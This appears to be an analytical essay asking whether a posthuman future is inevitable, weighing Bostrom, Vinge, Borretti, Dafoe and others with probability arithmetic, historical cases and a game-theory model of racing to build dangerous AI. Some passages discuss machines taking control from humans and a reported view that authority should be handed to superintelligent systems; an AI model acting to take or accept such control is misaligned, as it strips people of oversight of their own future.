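# Is a Posthuman Future Inevitable?

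## What it means to call a posthuman future inevitable

A posthuman is a being, or a condition of life, that differs so much from present humans that the word "human" no longer fits. The candidates include people with redesigned bodies, minds that run on computers, and machines more intelligent than anyone alive. Some writers hold that some kind of posthuman will succeed us whatever anyone now decides. Others hold that the outcome is contingent, meaning it depends on choices or accidents that could still go another way.

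In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. At the other end of the dispute, Borretti (2026) denies in *On Inevitability* that superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work) is inevitable, and argues that believing otherwise leads to a lot of bad reasoning about AI.

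Vinge and Borretti are closer than they look. Vinge claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will, and he gave a long paragraph to the possibility that it can't. Borretti allows that humans may well not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now. Identifying what they disagree about requires clarifying "posthuman" and "inevitable", since people use both words to mean several different things.

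### What counts as posthuman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls a condition posthuman if at least one of these holds:

- more than a trillion persons are alive;
- life expectancy exceeds 500 years;
- a large share of the population has cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum;
- most people have almost complete control of what their senses take in, most of the time;
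- psychological suffering has become rare;
- some other change has happened that is as large or as deep as one of these.

Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and somewhat arbitrary. It also has odd consequences. Two trillion people exactly like us, spread over many planets, would qualify by number alone, because the list doesn't require anyone to alter human nature, while a handful of people with rebuilt brains would not, because the items concern whole populations. Elsewhere Bostrom uses "posthuman" for individuals, "beings with vastly greater capacities than present human beings have", and there he presents becoming posthuman as something transhumanists (people who favour remaking human nature through technology) hope for. The difference matters to a forecaster because any one of the six items is enough to satisfy the list, which makes "a posthuman condition will arrive" a safer but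 less informative prediction than "people will upload their minds".

Writers usually have one of four routes in mind. One is biological enhancement, which would change the body directly. Bostrom calculates that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years, twice the minimum on his list.

Merging would join brains to computers. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil defends it as a continuation of what humans have always done, which is to expand how we think. He defines humans by this. If he is right, a merged being is still human, and merging never produces a posthuman. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same article that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you."

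Uploading means copying a mind onto a computer. In the procedure Bostrom describes, microscopes scan a preserved brain slice by slice. Software reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and adds models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer runs the combined model. Since an upload would be software, copying one might take minutes or hours, and with enough hardware the number of uploads could grow very rapidly.

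The last route is AI successors, machines that surpass humans without ever having been human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, is often treated as a halfway point.

Vinge also listed four routes, but he left out uploading and included the possibility that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since blocking one would leave the others open. But he also noted that all of them except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware. A stall in hardware would slow those three at once, so having four routes justifies less confidence than it would if they were independent.

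Posthumanity is one of four families of long-run scenarios that Bostrom describes, along with extinction, recurrent collapse and plateau. He distinguishes dying out from changing into a new form of life, and treats the latter under posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, a worldwide civilization repeatedly falls and recovers without ever reaching posthumanity or going extinct. This family has no precedent, because all the collapses in the historical record were local. In a plateau, technology either stays near its present level or advances for a while and then levels off before human life changes fundamentally. Posthumanity could come abruptly, through runaway growth in machine intelligence, or gradually.

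Anyone who calls a posthuman future inevitable by some date has to rule out the other three families up to that date. Extinction is hard to rule out, because a war or an engineered pathogen could end the species before any posthuman appears. Bostrom does not treat the good outcome as assured. He wrote in an earlier paper that how we deal with technologies such as machine intelligence may well determine whether we have a future at all.

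### Four predictions

"Posthumans will replace us" can mean that some posthumans will exist, that most people will become posthuman, that humans will disappear, or that machines will take control. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

A rich minority could live for centuries while everyone else went on as before, so the existence of some posthumans does not show that most people will become posthuman. If most people, and eventually all, did change, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone dying, through the kind of transformation Bostrom describes. But if, as Schneider worries, a person does not survive enhancement, that transformation would be a mass death that nobody noticed. Humanity could also be annihilated without ever producing posthumans.

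Humans could also lose control of the future and still survive. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would come to hold supremacy over the earth and that humans would live on under them much as horses and dogs live under us. He thought humans would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". Vinge's "end of the human era" is also a loss of control that humans might survive. He listed physical extinction as one possibility and thought it might not be the scariest.

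Machines could even take control without any change to human bodies or brains. Citing people familiar with discussions inside the AI company Anthropic, Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees there agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson responded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued publicly for human control, and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. All sides treat the handover as something people might agree to or refuse. The "will" in the employees' reported view is therefore a prediction about what people will choose, a much weaker claim than that their choice makes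 no difference.

### Possible, likely, inevitable, necessary

In its weakest sense, "it's coming" means only that a posthuman future is physically possible. Bostrom sees no fundamental obstacle to building the technologies it would need. That removes one reason to expect a plateau, but many physically possible things will never happen, such as the construction of a full-size copy of the Great Pyramid on the Moon.

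A stronger claim is that the event is very likely. Here the speaker has mixed two kinds of uncertainty, about how the world works and about what people will do, into a single number. Calling the event inevitable goes further still. It means that the event is bound to happen by a stated date under every course of action open to people. Let E be the event, T the date, and A the set of feasible policies. Then E is inevitable by T if

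for every policy a in A, P(E by T | a) ≈ 1.

The overall probability of E is an average of these conditional probabilities, each weighted by how likely people are to adopt the corresponding policy. This average can be high even if one of the probabilities is zero, so a very likely event need not be inevitable.

Suppose geologists put the chance of a landslide above a village within ten years at 95%, whether the villagers drain the slope, plant trees on it or leave it alone. A reporter who knows the village council well also puts the chance that it will vote next month to demolish the theatre at 95%. The vote will decide whether the theatre comes down, so the probability of demolition is also 95%. The two events are equally likely, but nothing the villagers can do makes the landslide less likely, whereas the councillors can save the theatre by voting no. This difference doesn't matter to someone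 betting on the events, but it matters to the councillors because they can still change the outcome.

Wang appears to expect superintelligence without considering it inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes his statement that "Superintelligence is arriving" and also reports that he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. These positions are consistent, because he can expect superintelligence on what he calls the "default path" and still believe that another path exists.

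Vinge claims that a posthuman future would come even if people tried to prevent it. He wrote that even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", progress toward the goal would continue, because each step in automation brings a competitive advantage. A steady trend in computer hardware cannot establish this claim, because the claim is about what would happen under policies that nobody has adopted. It needs an argument about how people and states would behave if they tried to stop.

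Much then depends on what counts as feasible, and for whom. A single councillor may be unable to save the theatre with one vote, even though the whole council could save it. Similarly, one AI company might be right that its own withdrawal would change little, but it doesn't follow that all companies and governments together could change nothing. Someone can also win the argument by definition, by excluding every international agreement from the feasible policies on the ground that states never keep them, so that all the remaining policies lead to a posthuman future. The case against such agreements may be good, but it has to be made openly, with evidence about states.

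"Necessary" means something different from "inevitable", though the two words often appear in the same sentence. Mills reports that the entrepreneur Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence exists, and that he has backed technology to amplify the brain with machine computation so that humans keep an advantage. On this view, merging with machines is necessary if people want to keep up with them. It doesn't follow that people will merge, since people often fail to do what is necessary. The need also arises only if superintelligence comes, so the argument can't be evidence that it will.

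### "Eventually" and "now"

Borretti objects to the word "inevitable" mainly because it covers the entire future, and almost anything will happen given enough time. He points out that human extinction is inevitable, if only because of thermodynamics. He therefore asks that every claim of inevitability include a number of years. For example, a person should call AGI "5-inevitable" and artificial superintelligence "10-inevitable", rather than just "inevitable". Others can then check the claim and, in time, may find it wrong.

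A claim of inevitability needs more than a number of years. Superintelligence within ten years could, like the theatre example, be very likely and still entirely up to us. Borretti's n therefore has to serve as the date T in the formula, so that an event is n-inevitable if it is close to certain within n years whatever feasible policy people follow.

When both parts are specified, the same event can be avoidable for one T and inevitable for another. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, to delay superintelligence to 2040. The project's researchers say that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. If they are right, it is avoidable for an early T and inevitable for some later one. Arguing over whether it is inevitable without giving a date would hide how far they agree with each side.

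Calling a posthuman future inevitable without saying when also invites a fallacy. Borretti imagines someone who argues that because humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, we should build superintelligent AI today. He compares this to reasoning that since I am going to die someday, it may as well be today. The conclusion follows only if waiting has no benefits, such as better methods of control, wider consent, or the value of the human years in between. People who make the argument seldom defend that premise.

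Borretti attributes a more careful version of the argument to executives at AI companies, who think that superintelligence is inevitable and coming soon, so they need to build it first and build it right. They avoid the fallacy because they assume a small n and assume that rivals would go ahead anyway. If both assumptions held, building might be defensible, so Borretti has to attack the assumptions themselves. He counts in effect two frontier AI companies, both in the same city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to move forward slightly, and asks how anything so centralized could be inevitable. This is an empirical argument about whether stopping is feasible, and a reader can reject it while accepting his rule about dates.

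Vinge, as it happens, had followed the rule in 1993. Noting that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Nor did he stop considering the alternative: among the essays and talks in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* is one from 2007 called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

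### Determinism and social shaping

The debate about AI rests on an older debate about what drives technology in general. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The opposing view, called the social shaping of technology, is that buyers, firms, armies, laws and habits do much to select which technologies people develop and how they use them. The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguish hard determinism, in which a technology's development follows inevitably once a culture has it, from soft determinism, in which social context still affects whether people adopt a technology and what it then does to them. Most historians of technology now reject determinism, though it remains common in public debate.

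Butler is an early source for the determinist view, and his letter shows how hard it is to hold consistently. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, with the pocket watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and called their eventual supremacy "simply a question of time" without giving a date. He then demanded that people destroy every machine at once. The letter is playful in places (he imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but the demand makes sense only if people can still prevent the machines' supremacy. Butler anticipated the objection that destroying them was impossible, and answered that in that case our servitude had already begun.

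Bostrom takes a position between the two camps. He says that one can accept that technological capability sets many of the ground rules for human societies without accepting a strong form of determinism. He grants that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or never. But he conjectures that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, as long as research does not effectively cease.

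## Arguments from the very long run

### The conjecture and its proviso

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box, whose volume represents everything technology could let us do. Where the sand lands determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. Similarly, a government can bring one capability forward by funding it. Neglected capabilities come later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made them achievable with very little effort.

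The analogy gives no reason to think that the pouring will continue. Bostrom accepts that someone could believe the conjecture and also believe that research will stop before it has found everything. So the conjecture can't show that a posthuman future will come under every feasible policy, because it doesn't cover a policy of stopping research. An argument for inevitability also needs the claim that research will continue whatever anyone decides. The usual reason for thinking so is competition between firms and states, which is a separate argument. Even with this addition, the conjecture would apply only over an unlimited stretch of time, because it has no date.

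Few people propose to end all research. More propose giving up one technology and keeping the rest, and the conjecture does bear on that proposal. Bostrom lists two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that it stays out of reach however long people work on it. Or people might continue research in general but never develop some technology that they could have developed and that an important capability depends on. Permanent, selective restraint would be an example of the second, so the conjecture implies that such restraint eventually fails. Bostrom's reason is that neglected technologies become easy to develop. A tiny effort is then enough if nobody is guarding against the technology, but whether it is enough to get round a ban depends on how well governments enforce the ban.

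Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, assumes instead that any technology the laws of physics permit will be realized if people invest enough in it. This condition applies to each technology separately, so the assumption implies nothing about mind uploading if nobody pays for it. He therefore also assumes that somebody will realize every such technology that promises economic or other benefits. He adopts both assumptions to narrow his topic and doesn't defend them. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* keeps Bostrom's proviso but drops the words "important basic", which makes the claim less plausible because it then covers capabilities that nobody would ever want.

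Even if humanity obtains a capability, it may not use it. Bostrom says this about capabilities in general, and it matters here because much of his list of posthuman conditions concerns what most people, or a large share of them, are like. In vitro fertilization has been available since 1978. The literary critic Adam Kirsch writes in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* that some eight million people owe their birth to it, which is about one for every thousand people alive. But most parents don't need it, and Kirsch expects gene editing to become standard prenatal care once people see it as a way to prevent disease. He may be right, but his prediction depends on what parents will want.

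The distinction is less reassuring when applied to superintelligence. Enhancing everyone would require billions of people to accept enhancement or be forced into it, whereas a single group that built and released a superintelligent machine could change the lives of people who never agreed to it.

### Could technology level off?

Even if research continued, technology might level off before human life changed fundamentally. Bostrom thinks a lasting plateau is unlikely, and he first argues against one near today's level.

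He points out that this would mean we have only just arrived at the final human condition, at a time when things seem to be changing faster than ever. That would be a strange coincidence, but people in the middle of an S-curve would also see rapid change, because growth is steepest about halfway to the ceiling. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute about this between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil grants that each individual technology levels off, but holds that new ones take over and keep the overall curve exponential. Modis thinks we are partway up one large S-curve. Past data can't easily settle the dispute, because an exponential looks much like the lower half of an S-curve. Modis has also had trouble locating ceilings. In 2005 he fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to stabilize around 72%, a figure he called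 notional. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%. The speed of recent change is therefore good evidence that we are not at a standstill today, but it does little to show whether there is a ceiling higher up.

A plateau would also break long-established trends. Bostrom calculates that at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. But in the same chapter he puts average growth over the three most recent decades at about 3% a year, which would make the world only about nineteen times richer in a century. More importantly, a richer world need not be a posthuman one. By figures he gives elsewhere, output per person rose nearly tenfold during the twentieth century without making people posthuman.

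The trend may also become harder to sustain. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, research effort would have to double every 13 years, growing about a thousandfold in 130 years. The number of human researchers can't grow like that for long. Machines that did research might make up the difference, but we can't tell from this estimate whether they would, because it describes research that people did.

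Bostrom's remaining argument is that we can already foresee specific advances, such as control of ageing, drugs that adjust personality, and far more powerful surveillance. He asks doubters whether they think these are impossible or merely slow, and whether nobody will achieve them in 50, 200, or even 10,000 years. This works well against someone who dismisses longer lives as science fiction, but it is a weaker argument for a posthuman condition, because some of the advances could leave us recognizably human, and the ones that would transform us most are also the furthest from what we can do now.

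A plateau well above the present level avoids the coincidence, so Bostrom asks what could cause one. He sees no obstacle in physics, and he argues that a long series of feasible steps would only delay posthumanity. For progress to stop, every route would have to require huge systems that tolerate no errors and can't be built by trial and error or tested in parts. He finds it unlikely that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI would all run into such a barrier. That would be surprising, but he assumes a civilization that never runs out of money or patience. A long series of feasible steps can still cost more than anyone will pay.

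People might also choose to stop technological development. Bostrom says this would produce a permanent plateau only if opposition to development grew strong enough, the policy of stopping reached every country and underground group, and it lasted for tens of thousands of years. He adds that if mind control or worldwide surveillance enforced the policy, life might change so much that it counted as posthuman anyway.

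It is fair to demand a permanent policy if the question is whether humans will remain human forever, but keeping them human until 2200 requires only a policy that lasts until then. The difficulty about surveillance depends on the last item of Bostrom's list, which includes any change as deep as the others. Under so wide a definition, a heavily policed world of ordinary, mortal people could be posthuman, and almost any successful effort to prevent posthumanity would count as achieving it. A person who fears being replaced by machines would probably call that world a bad human future.

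### The arithmetic of "sooner or later"

Much of the appeal of these arguments comes from the thought that anything possible will happen if we wait long enough. Whether it will depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is the same number h every year, the chance that the event happens within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

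A hazard of 5% gives a 92% chance within 50 years, and a hazard of 1% gives 39%. Both approach certainty as T grows. But if the hazard changes from year to year, the chance that the event never happens is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

and, as long as no single year makes the event certain, this product is zero only if the hazards add up to infinity. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, to 4.5%, 4.05% and so on. The hazards then add up to only 0.5, and the chance that the event ever happens is about 40%. Nearly all of that chance falls in the first 50 years, and after that waiting adds almost nothing.

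| Yearly chance | Within 50 years | Within 500 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% every year | 92% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 1% every year | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 20, then 1 in 21, 1 in 22, and so on | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| 5%, falling by a tenth each year | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An event can therefore be certain to happen eventually even if its hazard falls, provided the hazard falls slowly enough. Bostrom acknowledges this when he says that a cycle of collapse and recovery will end with probability one unless the chance of breaking out of it "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate", and he regards plateaus as similar. But the claim that posthumanity is inevitable depends mainly on ruling out this exception, which a long time horizon doesn't do.

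Certainty that something will end eventually can also be nearly useless if its yearly chance of ending declines slowly, because it may still be almost certain to outlast everyone now alive. According to Lindy's law, the longer a non-perishable thing such as a technology has lasted, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) expresses this as an expected remaining lifetime of a times the current age L, where a is a constant. The yearly chance of ending is then roughly (1 + a)/(aL), which falls as the thing ages, but slowly enough that it is still certain to end eventually. If the human condition followed this law with a = 1, then after 200,000 years it would be certain to end some day, but the chance of its ending in the next century would be about 0.1%. This calculation is only an illustration, since there's no good reason to apply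 the law to a period of such fast technological change.

These arguments assume that the event is possible. Fisher and Severini note that Bostrom's argument for posthumanity requires superintelligence to be feasible, which he considers likely but not guaranteed. Someone who is 90% sure that a technology is feasible can be at most 90% sure that it will ever arrive.

### What could make the hazard fall

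Diminishing returns to research could keep a posthuman future from being inevitable, even if nobody tries to prevent it. Suppose research effort stays constant and the yearly chance of a decisive breakthrough starts at 5%, then halves every 13 years, in line with the estimated decline in research productivity. The chance that the breakthrough ever comes is then about 62%. If effort grew fast enough to offset the decline, the yearly chance would not fall, so the result depends on how much societies keep spending on research.

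Political institutions could deliberately stop growth. Bostrom describes a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. In the past, if one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitors, and new surveillance methods might protect it from revolt.

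AI could help such a regime last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares this to the way scriptures and constitutions helped institutions survive for centuries because people could copy them unchanged. A regime could copy its AI supporters too, without worrying that their loyalty would fade. Countries might also use AI to make binding agreements that lasted even after every party regretted them.

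*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Autonomous agents can move across borders and multiply quickly, the police cannot frighten them into obedience, and they feel no loyalty to the regime. The two predictions differ mainly in whether they assume that rulers will be able to give AI systems lasting values. If rulers can, a regime might stop technology from changing for a very long time.

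A regime that uses advanced AI to lock itself in and prevent a posthuman future must first develop that AI. If the AI is already superintelligent, one kind of posthuman has arrived before the regime can prevent it. The regime would therefore need AI that can police the world but not surpass us, and it isn't clear that much separates these two levels of ability. Ordinary treaties and customs don't depend on advanced AI, but they are easier to abandon.

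Extinction could also come first. Kirsch reports in The American Scholar that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity destroys itself in the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year. If that risk stayed constant and a posthuman future had a 1% chance of arriving each year, the posthuman future would come first only about 85% of the time.

### Posthumanity as a means of survival

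Some people instead conclude from the risk of extinction that we have to become posthuman to survive. Economists have produced the most careful version of the underlying arithmetic. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a civilization whose yearly risk of destroying itself depends on its level of technology. The civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future time. If technology stops at any level where the risk is above zero, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In the paper's example, a shock returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

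Their paper is about technology, not human nature, so the argument also needs the premise that only posthumans could bring the risk down far enough. Bostrom offers some support for this when he suggests that a civilization with superintelligent foresight, spread over several solar systems, might have much better prospects of survival. Kirsch adds that bodies which need oxygen, water and food will never reach other galaxies. Ord is concerned with potential as much as survival. He writes that fulfilling ours would probably mean being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". On this view, a species that stayed as it is would eventually die out, and would waste most of its potential even if it survived for a long time.

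The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to posthumans. If they faced a constant extinction risk of one in a million each year, they too would be certain to die out eventually. Indefinite survival requires a risk that keeps falling, and being posthuman is at best one way to achieve that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that existential risk can rise and then fall even when each new technology is dangerous, because people who are already rich gain less from further consumption and become willing to give up more of it for safety. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. This is an argument against stagnation but not for posthumanity, since a society can develop vaccines and pandemic detection without altering anyone's brain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also concede that writers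 have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that today's danger is temporary.

Natural causes put little pressure on us to change over the next few centuries. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The latter bound comes to about 0.6% over five hundred years. The paper also uses the longer record of the genus *Homo* to get a bound ten times lower. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments we live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

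Most of the danger in the near future comes from technology. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites Ord's estimates that, over the next hundred years, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.01% from a natural pandemic and 3% from an engineered one. These are one philosopher's judgements, not measurements, but the second is 300 times the first, so both could be well off and engineered pandemics would still be the greater risk. If the estimates are even roughly right, staying at our present level of technology isn't safe. Rushing ahead isn't safe either, because some of the research that might make us posthuman might also kill us.

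The change itself might be dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the possibility that risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with them afterwards. In that case, stopping can lower the total risk by avoiding the dangers of further development. If building superintelligence carried a one-off 5% chance of extinction, that would equal about 4,500 years of natural risk at 1 in 87,000 a year. Anyone who recommends building it to help humanity survive would need to explain why it couldn't wait until the 5% was lower, and the answer would have to be that other human-made risks make waiting dangerous.

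Waiting would also waste little of our potential, at least on Ord's own view of the future. He writes that trillions of years lie ahead of us, and a delay of a thousand years would use up a billionth of just one trillion. Wasted potential is therefore a reason not to rule out posthumanity forever, but it is hardly any reason to hurry.

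## Arguments from competition and selection

### Bans and rivals

Competition is the usual reason for expecting research to continue no matter what anyone decides. Vinge thought that even frightened governments would continue the research, because the advantage of automation is "economic, military, even artistic". Forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". On this view, a country that bans superintelligent machines gives up its lead without preventing a rival from building them.

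A ban in one country can double the wait for a technology even if it does not ultimately prevent it. Suppose two equally good laboratories in different countries each have an independent 5% chance per year of making the decisive advance. While both are working, the advance is more likely than not within seven years. If a ban closes one, it takes fourteen years for the advance to become more likely than not. The delay would be shorter if the closed laboratory's staff moved to the rival, and longer if the rival had been relying on its results.

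Vinge used the same reasoning against attempts to make the machines safe. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could restrict superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and still use what they produced. Vinge answered that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the dangerous version. This also assumes that safety measures greatly reduce a machine's ability, but often they don't; good brakes, for example, let people drive faster.

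He called the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but he partly qualified this. He wrote that people are the initiators and are free to set the initial conditions, much as small things trigger a large avalanche, though he admitted that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. On this view, people have some influence over what kind of superhuman intelligence arrives but cannot prevent its arrival.

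It is hard to reconcile with his argument about safety rules, because rivals who would discard a cautious design would presumably discard cautious initial conditions too. It makes more sense if the initial conditions include the competition itself: how many rivals there are, how much they trust one another, and how close they are when the race starts.

### How rivalry narrows choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed account of how competition limits choice, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. A common argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe's reply, which he repeated in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*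 (2026) takes up a version of the door argument from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which people choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it.

His mechanism has four steps:

1. Groups of people live in different ways and use different technologies.
2. Every way of life needs resources to keep going, and most tend to spread, so groups eventually compete.
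3. When one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must either adopt it too or lose resources to the group that has it.
4. After enough rounds, the groups that remain are the ones with the technology, including some that never wanted it.

How much choice people have therefore depends on the scale. Someone can make a new kind of art if they want to, but spreading it everywhere takes money and requires that other groups not oppose it too strongly. Dafoe describes layers of selection, with psychology and culture at the bottom, economic and military competition above them, and the natural environment at the top, since a society that beats all its rivals can still ruin the land it lives on. A historian who studies one engineering decision sees people arguing and choosing, while one who compares civilizations over a thousand years sees the same useful technologies win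 again and again. Dafoe thinks both can be right about the scale they study.

One difficulty for the theory is that wars are rare, and few governments choose a housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe answers that people anticipate competition before it reaches them, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than wait to learn from crashes. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can explain almost anything adopted in peacetime as anticipation of competition.

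His strongest example is Japan, where the pressure came from outside and on a known date. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, and Japan stayed feudal for roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and then a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

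Japan shows that a society can refuse a useful technology for two centuries, much longer than most predictions allow for the arrival of superintelligence. The refusal ended because a country that had no part in it sent Commodore Perry with steamships. The sea had protected Japan until then, and a country on the Asian steppe would probably have had far less time. But if every state and company able to build superintelligence joined a ban, nobody would be in Perry's position unless one of them defected or a newcomer caught up. Dafoe's mechanism doesn't establish whether either would happen.

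The mechanism also assumes that the technology helps whoever adopts it. The Japanese could see for themselves what steamships did. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, so people pursue it for the gains they expect. If the first one killed everyone, including its builders, no wiser rival would be left to benefit from their mistake.

Dafoe doesn't conclude that people are powerless. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that a more global culture could change how selection works. He wants people who hope to steer history to know where the system will resist their efforts, so that they can work where their effects will last.

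### Two centuries of adoption

Pressure to adopt a technology also provokes resistance. Jedlička criticizes two recent scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out the opposition that people would organize.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, treat resistance to new technology as normal. In their model, firms that profit from an old technology offer the government money, votes or other support to block a new one, while consumers offer support for allowing it. The government also fears a dispute with another state, and it is more likely to win if it has advanced technology. As such disputes become more likely and power is spread more evenly among states, the government has more to lose by blocking the technology, so it blocks it less.

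To test this, they tracked the use of twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured the concentration of power among states as

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. The measure is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has everything. Milner and Solstad expect more rivalry, and so faster adoption, when it is low.

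They then ran an ordinary least-squares (linear) regression on about 82,600 observations. Each observation is the growth in one technology's use per person in one country in one year. They controlled for war, civil war, how democratic the country was, and its distance from places that already used the technology. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, predicted growth rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, about 31% faster. Over twenty years, a technology's use would slightly more than double at the lower rate and roughly triple at the higher one.

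The result is less firm than the number of observations suggests, because concentration has only one value per year. Milner and Solstad also ran a fairer test, averaging the data into 188 yearly figures, and the link survived. In that version, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Past concentration also helped predict later adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this shows an order in time and doesn't establish a cause.

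They therefore add the case of Sweden's railways. For more than a quarter of a century the Swedish parliament rejected proposals to fund railways, and private attempts failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the state committed to large investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. People had long known that trains could move troops, so the state changed its policy because defence seemed more urgent. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

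This supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry speeds adoption, but it is much weaker evidence that states can't refuse a technology. Milner and Solstad chose the twenty technologies partly because many countries used them, so a technology that states had successfully refused could not have appeared in the data. They also found no relation between concentration and how fast people invented the technologies, and invention is the step that matters most for superintelligence.

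Their theory is even somewhat encouraging for people who want rivals to hold back. States may find it easier to collude when a few of them have most of the power, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear technology. A contest between two dominant powers might therefore be easier to stop than one among ten.

### When building is the best move

Whether rivals would hold back depends on what they expect to gain and what they fear. Suppose two sides, which could be states or companies, each decide whether to build a dangerous machine. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, the gains cancel. If neither builds, both get 0. But building can also cause a disaster that costs each side 100 and wipes out any other gain or loss. Its probability is p if one side builds and q if both do. A side that builds alone can then expect

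(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100 = 10 − 110p.

If only one side builds, the other can expect −10 − 90p, and if both build, each can expect −100q. The figures are invented, but they show how much the expected outcomes depend on the risks.

| Chance of disaster | You build alone | Only your rival builds | Both build | Neither builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 2%, q = 5% | 7.8 | −11.8 | −5 | 0 |
| p = 12%, q = 14% | −3.2 | −20.8 | −14 | 0 |
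| p = 15%, q = 25% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −25 | 0 |

At p = 2% and q = 5%, building is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, building brings 7.8 instead of 0, and if the rival builds, building brings −5 instead of −11.8. Both sides therefore build and get −5 each, although both would have preferred 0. This prisoner's dilemma is the situation Vinge describes.

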